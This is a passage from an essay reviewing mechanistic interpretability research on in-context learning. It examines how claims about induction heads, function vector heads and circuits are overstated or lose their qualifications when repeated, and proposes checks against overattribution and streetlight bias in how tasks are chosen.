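The first two circuits are useless on each other's task, so the model apparently does the tasks in different ways. Yet a single circuit found using the mixed prompts is faithful to both. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. The faithfulness score doesn't reveal the mixture, so someone who didn't know about it might describe one mechanism where there are two.

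The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one did, which could mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one does and more. In seven pairs neither did. The box task supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Repeated sequences, the standard test for induction, were the exception, because both circuits transferred in all nine pairs. One circuit does seem to cover the kinds of literal repetition they tested.

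Few-shot learning is a much broader category than remembering boxes, so averaging function vector (FV) scores over many tasks may also have given one name to attention heads that serve different tasks.

### Heads whose role does not transfer

A head can pass several tests and still not do the job it is named for. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters use for short problems with numbers, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.9 nats on time problems and by at most 0.5 on other kinds. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' outputs. Restoring the most important head's normal output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

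Quirke tested whether this head causes the model to add times. When the head's output was copied from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.21 nats, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head was therefore carrying something about the prompt in general. Quirke reports no clean transfer for any head or group of heads tested in this way, though the full set of controls covered only about eight of 15 combinations of model and problem type.

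A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model lacks a portable representation of the task. To check the method, Quirke used a known function vector, which raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, although Hendel and colleagues' vectors had overridden the examples in a prompt. The outcome may depend on whether the prompt contains examples or an explicit request, or on whether the researcher adds a vector or overwrites the whole residual stream.

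Some roles seem to carry over between datasets. Yang and colleagues took the heads that they associate with recognising the label set in film-review sentiment, and removed them on other datasets. In three Llama models, this drove accuracy to nearly zero on three of those datasets and had a smaller effect on two more. The effect was generally weaker in the Qwen models. The heads that pick the right label, by contrast, varied a lot between datasets. The drop in accuracy from removing the label-set heads is weaker evidence of a shared role than showing that they perform the same function on each dataset, because removing a head that the model needs for many purposes would give the same result.

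### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same weakness. When they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, a probe could still predict their sentiment from the model's activations better than chance.

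The model had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words in the review, and the probe could learn from those. Méloux and colleagues propose also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what exceeds that baseline. For probes, this eliminated some false findings and shrank others. They call the baseline a very low bar. It helps less with ablation, since a random network has no few-shot accuracy to lose, but it does help with patching results that look exact. Gao and Gao applied the same reasoning when they discounted a perfect transfer that any transformer, even an untrained one, would have produced.

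They trace the false findings to the same lack of identifiability, made worse because researchers rarely say how uncertain an explanation is. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with error bars and explicit alternatives. Few of the studies of in-context learning compare the preferred mechanism with a specific rival in this way, though Yin and Steinhardt's is one of the exceptions.

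### How much the tracing tools cover

Sometimes a tracing tool gives no usable explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million more interpretable units, called features, and drew graphs of how these influence one another and the answer. By their rough estimate, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

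That doesn't mean they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour. The published cases are successes, which the researchers call a biased sample, and even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Nearly every prompt involved several routes to the answer. For the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route went through "Texas" to "Austin", and another went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Finding the first route shows that the model can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how much of the answer depends on that route.

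The method leaves a gap in explaining in-context learning because it takes the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. On a prompt with invented labels, a graph might show that information about "bar" reached the final token, but not why the heads attended to the lines about complaints, which is what accounts of induction and retrieval try to explain. Lindsey and colleagues consider their method a stepping stone and expect to replace it.

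### Checks that would have caught these failures

| Check | What it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Remove as many random components, of the same type and from the same layers | General damage that looks like the loss of a mechanism |
| Remove components chosen for an unrelated task | The shared components that Li and Subramani found in every circuit |
| Exclude components that also score high for a rival mechanism | Credit that induction heads got for heads that were also FV heads |
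| Remove the same parts from the circuit and the model, and search for the worst case | Backup heads and duplicate circuits |
| Test on fresh prompts, with new wording and difficulty | Circuits that fit only one variant of a task |
| When copying an activation, also copy one from a prompt with the same task | The time-problem head that carried no specific operation |
| Read the wrong answers | Vectors for shifting months that mostly gave a neighbouring month |

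Some of these checks have limitations. Excluding overlapping components can understate the role of a mechanism whose heads also do another job. New prompts help only if they differ in a way that matters, and another thousand sentences from the same template would not have exposed the box circuits. Random controls also need many samples, since a single sample can happen to include a head that the model needs.

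The easiest check is to state what remains unexplained. For the circuit with Mary and John, this would mean stating that 26 heads reach 87% of the model's score with every MLP in place, that the MLPs' role is unknown, and that removing certain heads makes the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 out of 3.56. For few-shot learning, researchers should report the accuracy without examples, the accuracy with the proposed mechanism alone, and the accuracy with only that mechanism removed. Readers need both of the last two to judge the claim because they can give very different estimates of the mechanism's share, as they did for Hu and colleagues' heads.

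## How the claims were repeated and how research subjects are chosen

Researchers can credit a mechanism with too much in their own study, or other people can do so when they summarise it. Olsson and colleagues were mostly careful about induction heads, but several later summaries dropped some of their qualifications. Bias can also enter earlier, when researchers decide which tasks and models to study, because their choice limits which mechanisms they can find.

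### One claim from 2022 to 2026

Olsson and colleagues qualified their claim with "might", gave causal evidence only for small models, and measured falling loss instead of few-shot accuracy. They called their case "circumstantial" and said they were publishing it partly so that others could build on it and establish the claim more firmly.

The paper's abstract includes the word "might", but the heading of its main part doesn't: "Arguments that induction heads are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning". Someone who skimmed the headings would come away with a stronger claim than someone who read the abstract.

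*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on the inner workings of language models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) surveys attention mechanisms, and much of it covers efficiency. The table compares their wording with the original and with *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which appeared in November 2026.

| Work | Role of induction heads in in-context learning | Limit to small models | Measure of in-context learning | Yin and Steinhardt's 2025 result |
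|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | "might constitute the mechanism for the majority" | Stated with the claim | Falling loss | Not yet published |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | "assumed critical" | Stated after the claim | Cites the GPT-3 paper on few-shot learning | Not yet published |
| Singh, August 2026 | "a primary mechanism" | Stated in a later summary | Not defined with the claim | Absent from the section on interpretability |
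| *Understanding AI from the Inside*, November 2026 | "causally support" it in an attention-only model | Stated with the claim | Falling loss, defined in another section | Cited in another section |

Zhao and colleagues are fairly cautious in their 2024 survey. They noted that the theory had been worked out for models with two attention layers and no MLPs, and they asked for more ablations. But for the term in-context learning they cite Brown and colleagues, who measured few-shot accuracy, so a reader would take evidence about falling loss as evidence about few-shot learning. They also describe function vectors, but in a different chapter, and don't discuss how the two mechanisms are related, which is understandable because Yin and Steinhardt's comparison came out a year later.

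Singh writes that Olsson and colleagues had six kinds of evidence for calling induction heads "a primary mechanism" of in-context learning. This drops the original "might" and treats six arguments of very different strength as if they all supported the same conclusion. The chapter's closing summary is much better, saying that the evidence is strongest in small models and that nobody has established whether it extends to the largest ones. The chapter doesn't mention Yin and Steinhardt, although the survey covers work up to May 2026.

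The same chapter has another weakly supported claim. Singh calls it a key finding that many circuits are universal across models of different sizes and training runs, and cites a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, but that paper analysed attention-only models with at most two layers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* limits its causal claim to the attention-only model and warns that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. It also reports that function vector (FV) heads come to dominate few-shot learning, citing Yin and Steinhardt. But that finding appears in a section on how features change during training, not in any of the review's three case studies of induction heads. Someone who looked up induction heads would probably miss the most important evidence against crediting them with few-shot learning.

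The strongest restatement is in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a survey from July 2026. It calls induction heads "key to the ability to learn in context" and says that isolated circuits like them can explain how a model learns new tasks from a prompt. It also says that the heads emerge suddenly. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports controlled experiments in which many heads acquired the behaviour gradually and their combined effect produced the sudden jump in performance.

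Other recent papers are more careful, so the claim hasn't simply become stronger with each repetition. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop during training, says only that induction heads formed alongside an increase in in-context learning, and that later results complicated the link. Quirke uses the shorthand "induction heads for in-context learning" in a list of early findings, but cites Yin and Steinhardt's distinction between the two kinds of head in the same section.

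Counter-evidence can also change when it is repeated. According to *Position*, Yin and Steinhardt found that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise each task in their weights. But their experiments measured which heads few-shot accuracy depends on and how the heads' scores change during training, neither of which shows that a model has memorised a task. Yin and Steinhardt also leave out a condition when they conclude that the impact of induction heads in larger models "approaches that of random ablations". This was true only after they excluded the heads that also had top FV scores.

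These few papers were not chosen at random, so they show that the qualifications can get lost, but not how often. No systematic count seems to exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions that Lan and colleagues called in 2026 for a shared platform to track and audit interpretability claims across papers, which suggests that the field still lacks a good way to do this. A researcher could estimate how often the qualifications get lost by taking a random sample of papers that cite the 2022 study and checking whether each one kept the "might", the model size and the measure. Omitting Yin and Steinhardt should count against a paper only if it came out late enough to include them.

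The measure is probably the most important of the three qualifications. The relative importance of induction heads and FV heads reverses depending on whether one measures token-loss difference or few-shot accuracy, so a summary that refers only to "in-context learning" without naming the measure can be right on one and wrong on the other.

### How researchers choose tasks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists cherry-picking among the field's problems. Researchers often report selected examples, a narrow range of inputs, or capabilities on which their method does well. They may leave out failures and not say how many inputs their explanation covers. The same review says that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. That figure, if correct, describes circuits that researchers chose to look for and then published. The share could be much lower for an arbitrary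 behaviour.

The tasks researchers usually choose also have simpler solutions than most. A programmer could write a few lines of code to repeat a string of random tokens, or to name the person in a sentence who receives a drink. This makes it easy to guess what the model might be doing and then look for it. But people mostly use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a short program. For those problems, finding the right hypothesis may be the hardest part, and success on simple tasks doesn't show that researchers can find it.

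Another worry is that a large model has so many possible combinations of heads that some will appear, by chance, to carry out almost any simple procedure. If a team tries ten tasks and writes up the one with the neatest circuit, readers need to know about the other nine. Papers rarely explain how the task was chosen, so it's hard to tell how often teams select tasks this way.

There are good reasons to study toy tasks despite these objections. Work on toy problems has often produced theories that helped with real ones. A simple task with a known solution is also a sensible place to try a new method, because researchers can drop a method that fails there before putting much work into it. And some small projects exist mainly to train new researchers. These reasons don't justify drawing conclusions about a whole capability from toy tasks, and people reasonably disagree about how much of the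 field's effort should go into such tasks.

Researchers who built some of the field's best-known explanations agree that the choice of tasks can mislead. Neel Nanda co-wrote the 2022 study of induction heads, Eric Todd led the work on function vectors, and Arthur Conmy helped trace the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. All three also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which criticises "streetlight interpretability".

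Several teams studying in-context learning have also used the same tasks. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection, as did 19 of Sabry and Belz's. Sharing tasks makes the studies easier to compare, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement on independent tasks would be. Many of these tasks require only a one-word answer, such as an antonym or a capital city. If FV heads are especially good at one-word relations, several studies could find that these heads drive few-shot learning, and that conclusion could still be wrong for longer answers.

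One remedy is to mix familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Mueller and colleagues published MIB, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, in 2025. It includes two much-studied tasks, simple arithmetic and the task with Mary and John, and two that had received little attention, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. If a method does well on the first pair and badly on the second, its developers may have tuned it to the tasks that everyone uses. But MIB only reduces the bias, because it still favours tasks with short answers that are easy to score.

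Researchers can also search without deciding beforehand what kind of head to look for. An induction score can only find heads that behave like induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how George Wang and colleagues (2025) instead estimated a measure of complexity for every head in a two-layer attention-only model and tracked it through training. Heads with similar jobs had similar curves. The researchers also found an undocumented circuit that a search for known types would miss, consisting of heads that memorise common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps. However, the method takes a lot of computing power, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

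### Whether a finding extends to other models

According to *Position*, most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often only one training checkpoint. Even a correct explanation of that model may not hold for others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that it isn't obvious what it means for two models to have "the same" circuit. Head 5 in one model has no particular connection to head 5 in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

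Trott proposes five ways in which components of different models might correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same thing.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in similar layers, either by number or relative to the model's depth.
- **Relations:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or structures among the weights.

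Induction heads do well by these standards. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, work with previous-token heads, and tend to occupy similar relative positions. Trott adds that their function is defined by tokens, which are what a language model works with, rather than by a category that people brought to the model. This is a reason to think researchers didn't settle on induction heads merely because they were easy to understand.

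To test the framework, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token. The data came from four sizes of Pythia, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and nine training runs of each size that differed in their random seed. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head pays from token i to the token before it. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

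Strong previous-token attention emerged at around step 1,000 of training, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia at about the same step. In larger models, the previous-token heads appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger. Their position varied more than their timing did between runs, and especially between sizes.

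This is an easy case, as Trott acknowledges. Previous-token heads are simple and useful, and all the models had similar architectures and the same training data. The test also covers only where the heads attend, not what they contribute. The 95% is less surprising than it sounds, because any set of models that went from low to high scores at about the same time would give a close fit.

The five comparisons also leave out how much of a capability the component explains, which matters most for overattribution. A head can have the same function, timing and connections in two models but be essential in one and nearly redundant in the other. This seems to be true of induction heads. They appear in many models, but Yin and Steinhardt found that their importance for few-shot accuracy changed greatly with model size. It is therefore much safer to assume that a new model has induction heads than that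 they drive its in-context learning.

### Streetlight effects in other sciences

Trott compares interpretability with cognitive science, where researchers want to learn about human minds in general but have long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Their results may hold only for those people. The problem is even harder in interpretability, because there is no agreed population of language models from which to take a representative sample.

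Stoeger and colleagues measured this bias in genetics in 2018, when they examined why most biomedical research concentrates on a small share of human genes. They could largely predict how many papers a gene would receive from a few of its chemical, physical and biological properties and from what was known about related genes in other organisms. So genes get attention partly because they are easy to work with and there is already research on them, while potentially important ones go unstudied. No comparable analysis exists for attention heads, but such an analysis could test whether a head's simplicity is a better predictor of how many papers discuss it than its effect on the model is.

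*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, by Hoelzemann and colleagues, shows experimentally that accurate data can make a search worse. People had to look for the most valuable of several options. When they received correct data about an option that was good but not the best, each person gained by taking it, so they explored less and nobody found the better one. Their groups did worse than groups without any data.

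Induction heads could have the same effect on a research field. They are a real discovery, with a simple definition and a quick test, so writing another paper about them is often safer for a research team than looking for something unknown. The comparison isn't exact, because participants in an experiment choose among fixed options, whereas studying one mechanism can give researchers the tools to find the next. For example, the search for function vectors used the same kind of interventions on attention heads as earlier work on circuits.

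### The case for starting where the tools work

When nobody knows where the answer is, it is reasonable to begin with what one can study, as long as one doesn't conclude that the answer must be there. The drunk in the joke is foolish because he looks for his keys under the streetlight even though he knows he lost them in the park. In 2022, nobody knew which components were responsible for in-context learning, and induction heads were a plausible candidate that researchers could test.

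Olsson and colleagues made a similar argument for publishing early. They expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted to establish a norm of reporting it even when it wasn't conclusive. This worked fairly well because their hypothesis was specific enough for others to check. They named a type of head, a way to identify it and a capability it should explain. Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt, and Şahin and colleagues all later tested the hypothesis, with mixed results. A vaguer claim, such as that in-context learning "emerges from many interacting components", would have been less likely to be wrong but would have given these researchers little to test.

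Almost three years passed between the original paper and Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, although they could hardly have made it before the work on function vectors appeared in 2023. During that time, anyone who read a short summary could easily have thought the question was nearly settled. The harm done by an early claim therefore depends a lot on whether the people who repeat it also repeat its limits.

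Some researchers doubt that mechanistic interpretability will ever be useful on a large scale. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate, argues that current work fails to explain much of models' performance and is therefore probably far from useful, but admits that it's hard to be confident that a new field won't work. The point about performance is a good reason not to treat a few well-understood circuits as evidence that the rest will soon be understood.

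Another response is to train models that are easier to study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes weight-sparse training, in which researchers force most weights to be exactly zero, leaving much smaller circuits for each task. But these models perform worse than ordinary models of the same size, and researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their circuits may also differ from those in ordinary models, so they can suggest how in-context learning could work without showing how an ordinary language model does it.

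In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes choosing research subjects by their usefulness instead. His team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and towards problems that matter for the safety of current models. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and have checkable results. This gives researchers a better reason to pick a task than a neat circuit, and makes it harder to mistake a satisfying explanation for a useful one. Streetlight bias remains, since people will still prefer proxies that are easy to measure. The approach may also lead to less work on questions like how in-context learning works, where an answer could take years to become useful.
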